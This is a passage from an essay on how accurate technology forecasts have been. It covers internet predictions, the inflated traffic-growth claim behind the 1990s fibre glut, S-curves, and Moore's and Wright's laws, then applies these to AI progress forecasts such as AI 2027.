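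The software studies have the same limitation. In the example above, output can rise by only 26% because people still do half the work. An AI that could also test the software, fix it and decide what to build would remove that limit. Some other limits would remain, since app users have only so many hours in a day and more apps have not yet led to more use. If releases begin to catch up with coding as AI takes over testing and review, the human bottleneck is easing. If releases still lag far behind once AI has taken over those jobs, the cause must lie outside the AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

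## What people predicted about the internet

The economist Paul Krugman once argued that artificial intelligence might have large economic effects, but that history suggests they will take longer to arrive than many people expect. Krugman recalls that several readers replied by quoting his 1998 forecast that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Being wrong about the internet doesn't make him wrong about AI, but the internet is a good test of how people forecast a new technology, because well-informed people on both sides made predictions with dates, and we now know how most of them turned out.

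The famous predictions are a biased sample, since people mostly repeat the ones that now look brilliant or ridiculous. Elon University and the Pew research group keep a database of early-1990s predictions that covers a wider range. Its entries record who predicted what and when, but not whether it came true, so the database doesn't provide a success rate.

### Phones, films and a network of networks

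One of the earliest detailed forecasts came from people who were building the network. Robert Taylor ran the Pentagon office that was planning to link 14 computers into the ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, and J. C. R. Licklider had run the same office earlier. In *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), they expected the half-dozen groups then sharing interactive computers, about a thousand people in all, to grow into a "network of networks". People would meet through common interests rather than location. They would subscribe to investment advice and event listings, and each would have an OLIVER, a program that learned their habits and handled minor matters.

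Licklider and Taylor thought such systems could reach a critical size in "as little as six years" if everyone joined in. The public began to use the internet in large numbers only about 25 years later. Six years was Licklider and Taylor's best case, and they had identified some serious obstacles themselves. Computing costs were halving every two years, so the $5 an hour they allowed for a processor would fall below 65 cents in six years. But transmission costs were falling much more slowly, and cheap terminals needed a mass market, which couldn't exist until terminals were cheap.

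Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, was also right about the technology. According to Quartz, his book *The Road Ahead* (1995) described a "wallet PC", a pocket-sized computer for email, schedules, photographs and satellite navigation. Apple released the iPhone twelve years later. Gates also expected viewers to choose any programme at any time instead of waiting for a broadcast. The astronomer Clifford Stoll disagreed in *Silicon Snake Oil*, published the same year. He wrote that video on demand would "remain a dream", in a passage quoted in The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, ‘Newsweek’ takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017). He also didn't believe his telephone would merge with his computer. Gates was right on both points, although he expected cable and telephone companies to lead the change in television and thought future phones would look much like those of 1995.

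Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet (a standard way of connecting computers in a building), predicted in the magazine *InfoWorld* in December 1995 that the internet would "in 1996 catastrophically collapse". According to Elon University, he gave eleven reasons, including that the network coped badly with overloads and that flat-rate fees could never pay for the capacity it needed.

By "collapse" Metcalfe meant a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users would lose a billion hours. In the largest outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL, they lost 118 million. In April 1997 Metcalfe ate his column with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) apologised for being wrong about 1996 but added "I stand by my story", because the internet had slowed down and suffered large outages. Capacity was short, as he had said,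 but he was wrong that nobody would pay for more. Within a few years investors had funded far more than was needed.

### Shops, newspapers and the fax machine

Stoll's most famous predictions appeared in *Newsweek* on 27 February 1995. He had been online for two decades and had written a bestseller about catching a ring of hackers, so he knew the network well. He ridiculed a forecast by Nicholas Negroponte, director of the MIT Media Lab, that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Stoll objected that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money, and that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet in a month.

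Stoll's description of early 1995 may well have been accurate, but it was out of date within months. Amazon began selling books online that July, and, according to The 1995 Blog, Alaska Airlines was selling tickets online by the end of the year. He also wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. Newspaper circulation has since fallen by more than half in most developed countries, according to Quartz.

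Later retellings have made Stoll look worse than he was. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* says he claimed that hardware and software would "top out in the mid-90s" and expected the internet to die after 1996, but the column it reprints contains neither prediction. Quartz repeats the claim that he expected the technology to stop improving. Stoll complained that the internet was oversold, full of unedited information and prone to harassment and anonymous threats. Those complaints have held up much better than his forecasts about shopping, though he was right to doubt that shops would become obsolete, since by the mid-2020s Americans still did only about a sixth of their retail spending online.

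In 2010 Stoll wrote of the column, "Wrong? Yep." He explained that he had been trying to counter widespread commentary about how the internet would solve everyone's problems. That was reasonable, but his denials were as confident as the exaggerated promises he was answering.

Krugman published his forecast in the June 1998 issue of *Red Herring*, a technology magazine. The forecast concerned Metcalfe's law, the rule that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of the number of users. Ten people can form 45 pairs, for example, and twenty can form 190. Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other!" (reproduced in Econlib, 2014). He thought the internet's lack of economic impact would be clear by about 2005.

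Krugman doesn't remember writing this "throwaway piece" and supposes he was trying to be provocative. He had attributed the remark to a different article until Snopes traced it to *Red Herring*. He accepts that he was wrong to predict that the internet would peter out. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives him no credit for that prediction but considers the economic half of his forecast more defensible.

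Krugman's economic prediction had also failed by the date he set for it. Productivity growth didn't fall as he had predicted in the same article (Econlib 2010), and he later conceded that he had been wrong to doubt a productivity boom. But American productivity growth slowed again from about 2005, while internet use kept rising, so someone who looked only at productivity statistics after that date could still underestimate the internet's effects.

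Forecasts of how many people would go online were more accurate. *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a 1998 report for the US Department of Commerce by Margherio, Henry and colleagues, cited an estimate that a billion people might be connected by 2005, up from 100 million. Quartz puts the number online at about 361 million in 2000 and nearly two billion in 2010, so the estimate was close.

### Governments, borders and daily life

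Some of the boldest predictions about the internet were political. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* to protest a new American law that restricted indecent material online. He told the world's governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather" and that people online would form their own social contract.

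The Supreme Court struck down the law's main restrictions on indecency in 1997. Barlow's side won, but in a national court under a national constitution, which is hardly evidence that governments had lost their authority. Since then, governments have taxed online sales, fined internet companies and blocked websites, and China filters its citizens' access to much of the foreign internet. Twenty years after the declaration, Barlow still maintained that cyberspace was naturally immune to sovereignty. No single government controls the internet, but he had claimed much more than that.

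Negroponte expected something similar. In *Being Digital* (1995) he compared the nation-state to a mothball that would evaporate, and he was badly wrong. The same book described the "Daily Me", a newspaper assembled for one reader, much like today's personalised news feeds. He had worked on the technology and could see what it made possible, but that knowledge was little help in predicting whether countries would survive.

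The journalist Frances Cairncross predicted in *The Death of Distance* (1997) that distance would no longer determine the cost of communicating electronically. This came true, and a video call to another continent now costs no more than one to the next street. But cheap communication didn't end borders, because people still live, work and pay taxes in particular countries.

Stoll thought that "no computer network will change the way government works". As evidence, he reported that a candidate in a wealthy New York county had put all his policy papers online and fewer than 30 voters had logged in. That experiment showed how few people used such services in 1995. His general claim is harder to judge, because political campaigns and tax returns have moved online but parliaments and ministries still govern.

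Licklider and Taylor thought online life would be happier because people would choose companions who shared their interests. They also warned that the network could widen inequality if access became a privilege instead of a right. Stoll thought computers would isolate people. All three writers described things that happened to many users, but none proposed a way to measure the overall effect.

Stoll, the sceptic, was too optimistic about privacy. He expected "simple obscurity" and the high cost of collecting information to protect people from being traced. Licklider and Taylor came closer, predicting that an OLIVER would record who its owner's friends were and what the owner bought. But they imagined this information serving the user, and said little about companies using it to sell advertising.

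### Traffic doubling every 100 days

The most expensive mistake concerned a number that people could have checked. From 1997 onwards, executives, journalists and officials repeated that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. A year contains 3.65 periods of that length, so traffic would grow by

2^(365/100) ≈ 12.6 times a year

Growth of 12.6-fold a year compounds to about 25,000-fold over four years, while doubling each year compounds to only 16-fold.

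Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, had been measuring the traffic with his colleague Kerry Coffman. Their 1998 paper, *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, found that it was growing about 100% a year, apart from a burst in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko, in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, later gave estimates for traffic on the main American networks each December. The doubling times in the last column follow from his figures:

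| Period | Monthly traffic at the start | Monthly traffic at the end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 1 terabyte | 16 terabytes | 12 months |
| 1994 to 1996 | 16 terabytes | 1,500 terabytes | Just under 4 months |
| 1996 to 2002 | 1,500 terabytes | 80,000 to 140,000 terabytes | 11 to 13 months |

The claim was roughly true for two years, when web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online. People kept applying that growth rate long after those two years. Most companies kept their traffic figures secret after 1994, so Odlyzko had to rely partly on circumstantial evidence. But his estimates for the later years would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand for the claim to hold.

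A simple calculation could have exposed the error without any company's data. A common version of the claim was that traffic doubled every three months. The main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that if this traffic had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, each of 500 million users would have had to receive about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that received at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

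The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNET, one of the largest network companies. Margherio and colleagues presented it as a fact in their introduction and credited UUNET a few pages later. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said". Dreazen's Wall Street Journal report, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, found that UUNET's parent company, WorldCom, was the only source for the figure in reports by both the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission. Anyone who read only the government reports and the Associated Press story might have thought that several organisations had confirmed it.

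According to Odlyzko, UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet. WorldCom also said the figure referred to capacity and denied meaning to mislead anyone. Yet in September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer was still telling the *Washington Post* that internet *usage* had doubled every three months for five years.

Many experienced engineers at large networks were convinced by the late 1990s that the claim was false, according to Odlyzko's 2010 summary of their recollections. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found the claim useful when they asked for bigger budgets. When Odlyzko persuaded managers at AT&T's internet division that overall traffic was only doubling each year, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so the correction meant that the company was gaining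 market share instead of losing it, which weakened the case for more money.

### Too much fibre

Network companies built for the growth they had been told about. Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold. Better equipment could send 100 times as much data through each fibre, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

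That fourfold figure may seem too low if internet traffic doubled every year. But at the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing 10% a year, and private data networks used the other 45% and were growing 40%. Four years later, total demand would be

0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 4.0

times its original level. If internet traffic had really grown 12.6-fold a year, the last term alone would have been about 2,500, and even a 500-fold increase in capacity would have been much too small. The builders were responding sensibly to a false number.

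Investors believed it too. In 2000 the head of the network company Level 3 told financial analysts that the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand. Dreazen reported that by 2002 companies were using only 2.7% of the installed fibre. Bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years, and most long-haul data companies filed for bankruptcy. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, had planned for demand to double each year, but it also failed, partly because rivals who believed the faster figure had flooded its market.

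Noam (2006) puts the telecoms industry's debts at over $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion. The dot-com bubble burst at the same time, and the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Odlyzko thinks the traffic claim may have helped inflate that bubble too. If the internet was growing 16-fold a year, almost any amount of spending to be first in a market could seem worthwhile.

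The false figure was one of several causes. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that the boom makes sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation. The evidence in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* that companies built too many routes depends on counting the fibre they swapped with or leased from each other. Whether they built too many routes is also a narrower question than whether they created too much capacity, because new equipment multiplied what each fibre could carry. WorldCom also had billions of dollars of accounting irregularities, which traffic forecasts cannot explain.

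After the crash, long-distance capacity was cheap, and the internet later changed commerce and media. By 2002 Odlyzko had calculated that carrying a broadband customer's data over the main networks would cost about $3 a month. The high transmission cost that had worried Licklider and Taylor was no longer much of an obstacle, although the investors who had helped to lower it had lost large sums.

Odlyzko measured internet traffic accurately but was less successful at predicting what people would do with the network. In the same 2002 talk, he concluded that people would mostly download files instead of streaming video, and that at the costs of the time, the internet posed no threat to the video-rental chain Blockbuster. File downloads did account for much of the traffic then, but Netflix began streaming in 2007, and Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

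### More impressive and more mundane than expected

Sorting the predictions by subject shows a clearer pattern than sorting the forecasters into winners and losers:

| Kind of claim | Which side came nearer | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Enthusiasts, clearly | Licklider and Taylor's best case was decades too early |
| Adoption | Enthusiasts on the number of users | The industry's traffic figure was far too high |
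| Business | Enthusiasts on online shopping and video, sceptics on the survival of shops | Investors paid for growth that had ended in 1996 |
| Politics | Neither | Enthusiasts expected states to lose control, and Stoll expected no change |
| Daily life | Mixed | Both sides treated one effect of the network as the main one |

Few forecasters in the mid-1990s expected the internet to reach as many people or do as much as it does now, and the sceptics thought much of this impossible. More than five billion people use it, many through a pocket device that does more than the one Gates described.

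The internet's effect on how people organise society was more mundane than enthusiasts predicted. Barlow expected a civilisation beyond the reach of governments, but people use the internet to shop, watch films, do their jobs and argue. Interviewed by Chidley (1995) in *Reality Check*, Stoll predicted that it would provide "a rather mundane view of our very, very mundane world". That was a fairly accurate description of what people put on it. But ordinary uses can have large effects, and online shopping and news transformed two industries without bringing about the political change that the enthusiasts had promised.

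### Amara's law

People often summarise this history with **Amara's law**, which holds that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, but the idea is older than the name. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), Licklider quoted what he called a modern maxim, that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Neither man is known to have based the claim on a study.

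The fibre companies' predictions fit the saying well. They overestimated demand for the next few years, and few of them foresaw how much video the network would eventually carry. But many other predictions don't. Stoll underestimated online shopping in the short run, since Amazon opened within five months of his column. Barlow and Negroponte overestimated the internet's long-run effect on the power of states.

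Other technologies from the same period also fit Amara's law poorly. According to Quartz, forecasters in the early 1990s expected virtual reality to become a mainstream medium within a few years. Three decades later the headsets work, but far fewer people use them than the forecasters expected. The law is right about the short run here, but so far people have overestimated the long-run effect too. People associate the law with the internet because the internet succeeded, and they rarely apply it to inventions that never caught on.

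The saying also doesn't specify when the short run ends. If a technology disappoints after five years, or even thirty, a believer can claim that the long run hasn't started yet. To test the saying, someone would have to collect forecasts of many technologies, including ones that failed, and define the short and long run before looking at the results. Until then, it is a useful reminder that a crash doesn't prove a technology worthless, but it gives no reason to expect any particular disappointing technology to recover.

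## Why some technology trends continue and others stop

The companies that laid too much fibre in the 1990s had extended a growth rate that was already out of date. Other trends have lasted for decades after people first noticed them, so the companies' mistake doesn't discredit extrapolation in general. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), extrapolation assumes that the future is a logical extension of the past, and it becomes unreliable if the forces behind a trend change substantially. AI 2027 relies on extrapolation for most of the period up to the end of 2026, so it helps to know which trends tend to last.

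### Exponential and S-shaped curves

No physical quantity can grow exponentially forever. Sales of a new product slow down when most people who want one have bought it, and an epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect. The usual model for this is the **logistic curve**, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, define by its rate of growth:

growth rate = *k* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*L*)

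Here *y* is the current size, *k* sets the initial pace and *L* is the ceiling. While *y* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. Growth is fastest when *y* reaches half the ceiling, then slows, which gives the curve its S shape.

Suppose three quantities start at 1 and at first double about once a year. One has no ceiling, and the other two have ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000.

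| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 6,210 | 943 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 | 999 |

For the first five years, the three curves stay within about 3% of each other. By year 14, the exponential is 17 times as high as the lowest curve, and one S-curve ends up ten times as high as the other. Few real measurements are accurate enough to reveal a 3% difference. For example, the upper end of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon is 11 times the lower end.

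Better measurements may not help either. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Before that point, even unlimited perfect measurements would contain no information about where the ceiling is. Something similar can happen when a technology's first users differ from everyone else, because early sales then show only how enthusiasts behave.

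Forecasters who assume an S-curve make mistakes too, usually by expecting growth to stop too soon. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. They also note that people have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, while production has kept rising.

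Every exponential is probably the start of an S-curve, as people often say when they object to AI forecasts, but this doesn't show whether AI progress will level off before it produces a superhuman coder or long afterwards. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know what is driving the growth and what could stop it.

### Moore's law

Gordon Moore was research director of the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made the best-known extrapolation in technology. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, from 1959 to 1964. Each point showed the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, and this number was doubling every year. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) extended the line from about 50 components to 65,000 in 1975.

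Moore was forecasting further ahead than his data went back, but he also looked for obstacles to the trend. At the spacing engineers could already achieve, 65,000 components would fit into about a quarter of a square inch. Heat seemed manageable because flat circuits have a surface to cool, and he thought that raising the share of working chips required only engineering effort. He saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, but called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

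Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) checked the forecast against a new 16,384-bit memory chip. He attributed much of the progress to packing components more densely. The lines on a chip had shrunk from about 25 micrometres wide in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which by itself makes room for 25 times as many components. He now expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years, which became known as Moore's law. Over 40 years, doubling every year would mean a trillionfold increase, while doubling every two years would mean a millionfold one, so even this successful forecast would have failed badly without the correction.

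Transistors kept shrinking partly because smaller ones were faster and cheaper and used less power. Each generation of chips therefore attracted new buyers, whose money helped pay for the next.

### Solar power

Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents. Official forecasters nevertheless kept expecting the decline to slow.

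In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, the average projection implies a fall of 23%, while the actual fall was about 80%. The modellers didn't intend these figures as forecasts, but their models informed climate policy. Many models assumed a minimum, or "floor", cost for solar power, and actual costs repeatedly fell below it. Way and colleagues know of no evidence that such floors exist.

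Forecasts of solar installations were also too low. Koomey describes a well-known graph of projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay flat. Researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, point out that even the IEA's ambitious net-zero scenario of 2022 projected that annual installations would peak at 657 gigawatts (GW) in 2040. The world installed 593 GW in 2024.

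These forecasters made the opposite mistake to the fibre companies by assuming a limit without evidence. Some limits are real, though, and looking at each part of a cost can reveal them. According to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, the cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar plant have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of a wind farm, such as installation and permits, haven't fallen at all. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to about $8 by 2050.

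Solar power's growth will also have to slow, because demand for energy is limited. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036.

### Aircraft speed

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew through the air at about 30 miles per hour in 1903. In 1967 the X-15, an American rocket plane, reached 4,520 miles per hour. Between those flights, the top speed doubled about every nine years. No crewed, powered aircraft has beaten the X-15 since. If the doubling had continued, the record would now be around 460,000 miles per hour, about 18 times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

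Airliners stopped getting faster even earlier. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised about as fast as today's airliners. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but retired in 2003 without a successor.

Each increase in aircraft speed became more expensive because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and, at higher speeds, the air heats an aircraft enough to weaken ordinary aluminium. But the X-15 flew much faster than sound, so physics alone didn't keep airliners below that speed. Cost and demand mattered more, because Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a subsonic jet and most travellers preferred a cheaper ticket. The United States shrank the market further in 1973 by banning civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Satellites and missiles also took over some of the jobs for which air forces had wanted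 faster planes.

Aircraft continued to improve after 1967, but in safety, fuel use and price rather than speed. A forecaster who tracked only speed would have been wrong about the trend, and might also have wrongly concluded that aviation had stopped improving.

### Nuclear power

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Some of his defenders say he meant nuclear fusion. According to *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, he was probably talking about fission, which existing reactors use, but was speaking only for himself. The electricity industry was sceptical at the time. One company president called the idea "a myth" because fuel accounted for only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, someone would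 still have to pay for the power stations and wires.

The capacity forecasts of the 1970s were more careful but still far too high. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, by Goodman and Krymm of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reported that world nuclear capacity had grown from 7.1 GW in 1965 to 92 GW in 1975, or about 29% a year. Its main estimate for 2000 was 3,600 GW, but at the end of 2006 the world had about 370 GW.

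The forecasters expected growth in nuclear capacity to slow. At the earlier rate of 29% a year, capacity would have reached about 56,000 GW in 2000, but their estimate implied growth of only 16% a year. They also discussed problems with financing, regulation and public acceptance. So forecasters can expect a trend to slow and still overestimate it by a factor of about ten. A later IAEA projection, made when capacity had reached about 109 GW, lowered the estimate for 2000 to between 1,030 and 1,650 GW, which was still several times too high.

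The errors were similar in the United States. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* cites a 1972 government forecast of 825 to 1,500 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences gives the actual figure as 98 GW.

Slower growth in demand was one cause of the shortfall. Gielecki and Hewlett report that American electricity use grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, but only 2.9% a year over the next two decades. Over 26 years, the higher rate multiplies demand by eight and the lower one by about two, so slower growth could explain a nearly fourfold error. The full shortfall was at least eight- to fifteenfold, which leaves a factor of roughly two to four for other causes to explain.

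Cost was another obstacle for nuclear power. Reactors begun in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those begun ten years earlier. Companies had moved to large designs before they had much experience with small ones, and most American reactors were custom-built, so builders had little chance to learn by repetition.

Stricter regulation after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island added to these costs, but it can't have started the decline. American companies placed their last reactor order of the twentieth century in 1978, and by 1994 they had completed none of the reactors they ordered after 1973. Physics wasn't the obstacle either, since France went on to get about three-quarters of its electricity from fission.

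### Moore's law and Wright's law

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested extrapolation more systematically than by picking out famous trends that lasted or stopped. It used cost and production data for 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. The researchers chose a date in the past, fitted a formula to the data from before that date, and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

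Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting the cost of technologies. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. In Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison.

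The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially as well. Suppose total production doubles every two years and cost falls 10% a year. Cost then also falls 19% with each doubling, so both laws fit the data. If production growth slowed to a doubling every four years, Moore's law would still predict a fall of 10% a year, while Wright's law would predict about 5%. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' errors were usually in the same direction.

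In Nagy and colleagues' data, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a **random walk with drift**, which means that each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random surprise. The effect of each surprise is permanent, so an unexpectedly expensive year raises the expected cost in every later year.

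In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error (the square of its typical size) is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term in the bracket comes from future surprises, which accumulate. The second comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, an error that every additional year compounds. The two terms are equal when a forecast looks as far ahead as its data go back, and beyond that point the error in the drift dominates.

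The test of the model covered 53 technologies and more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years. Real errors were larger than the simple formula predicts, because a surprise in one year tends to carry over into the next. Once adjusted for this, the model matched the errors well, although progress over the longest periods was slightly slower than forecast.

Their forecast for solar modules shows how the method works. In 2013 a module cost 82 cents per watt. They had 33 yearly changes to work with, a drift of −0.10 and a typical surprise of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead:

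1. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17), or about 15 cents.
2. The bracket is 17 + 17²/33, or 25.8. Allowing for surprises that carry over raises it to 47.4.
3. The typical error is 0.15 × √47.4, or 1.03 on the logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2.8 in either direction.

The price in 2030 therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being between 5 and 42 cents, and about a 5% chance of being higher than in 2013. The same method gives a central forecast of 30 cents for 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the module cost that year at about 26 cents in 2020 money, so the forecast has been close so far.

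The formula describes only technologies that are already improving steadily. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. Way and colleagues say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Someone in the 1950s could not have used the formula to tell that solar power would become cheap and nuclear power would not.

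### Four questions to ask about a trend

These cases suggest four questions to ask about a forecast that extends a trend. How long has the trend lasted? How far beyond the data does the forecast go? Can the money, labour, energy and demand behind the trend keep growing? Is the trend close to a known limit?

| Trend | Record | Years ahead | Could its inputs and demand keep growing? | Nearby limit | What happened |
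|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per chip, 1965 | 6 years | 10 | Yes, because cheaper chips found new buyers | None that Moore could find | Continued |
| Solar module cost, 2013 | 33 years | 10 | Yes, because solar supplied little of the world's energy | None known | Continued |
| Top aircraft speed, 1967 | 64 years | 10 | No, because few customers would pay for more speed | Heat and drag | Stopped |
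| World nuclear capacity, 1975 | 20 years | 25 | No, because costs were rising and demand was slowing | Total demand for electricity | Slowed sharply |

The length of a trend's record is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the trend will continue. Of the four cases here, aircraft speed had the longest record but stopped rising, and Moore's prediction was right even though it rested on the shortest. The questions about inputs and limits separate the cases better, but that is easier to see in hindsight. In 1975, for example, many experts thought that expensive oil would increase demand for nuclear power.

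### The inputs behind AI progress

When AI 2027 came out, METR's time-horizon data covered about six years, and the forecast for a superhuman coder extended two years ahead. That is a modest extrapolation in time compared with these cases, but a very large one in ability, since the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon at least a thousand times as long as any METR had measured. Farmer and Lafond also found that the fastest-improving technologies were the least predictable.

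Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, which gives the superexponential version of AI 2027's forecast some precedent. But that acceleration took many decades, and the forecast requires it within two or three years.

AI's inputs can't grow at their recent pace for long. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had been rising about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $1 trillion in eight years. Investors could stop paying well before then if revenue fell behind.

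Electricity sets a similar limit. AI 2027 projects that AI will use 38 GW at the end of 2026, about 1% of the world's average electricity output. If that amount doubled every year, AI would need all the world's electricity by about the middle of 2033. Growth would have to slow years earlier, because companies take much longer to build power stations and grid connections than to order chips.

Neither limit rules out a superhuman coder in 2027, because spending and power use could each double once or twice more. The limits matter more for later dates. If AI hasn't begun to replace these inputs with much better algorithms by the early 2030s, progress will probably slow, and forecasts that extend today's pace to 2035 or 2040 will be too high.

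## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Moore's law, solar power and aircraft speed are hand-picked cases, so they can't show how often technology forecasts succeed. To estimate that, a few researchers have collected old predictions in bulk and counted how many came true. Many of the success rates they found are between a third and a half, but some are below 10% and others are close to 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the researchers chose and scored the predictions.

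### One hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. The book lists 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how the list turned out.

Eight experts marked each prediction on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant that it might still happen, and a 5 meant that the expert wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower, according to Muehlhauser (2017), who reviewed the study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. This rule is fairly strict, because a prediction given a 2 by five experts and a 3 by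 the other three would average about 2.4 and not count as accurate, even though most of the experts thought it had come true.

About 45% of the predictions passed. The experts gave their best marks to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and digging.

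In computing and communication, about 80% of the predictions were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright attributes this to computers already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, a trend (Moore's law) that continued. This is encouraging for anyone who extrapolates AI progress, but the 80% probably comes from a small number of predictions, since 100 predictions in nine fields average about 11 per field. Kahn and Wiener also only had to predict what would exist by 2000, so a device that arrived in 1970 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999.

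Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their main list, which could mean several things. But they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 5 to 1, or 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave the innovations on the main list a probability above 83%.

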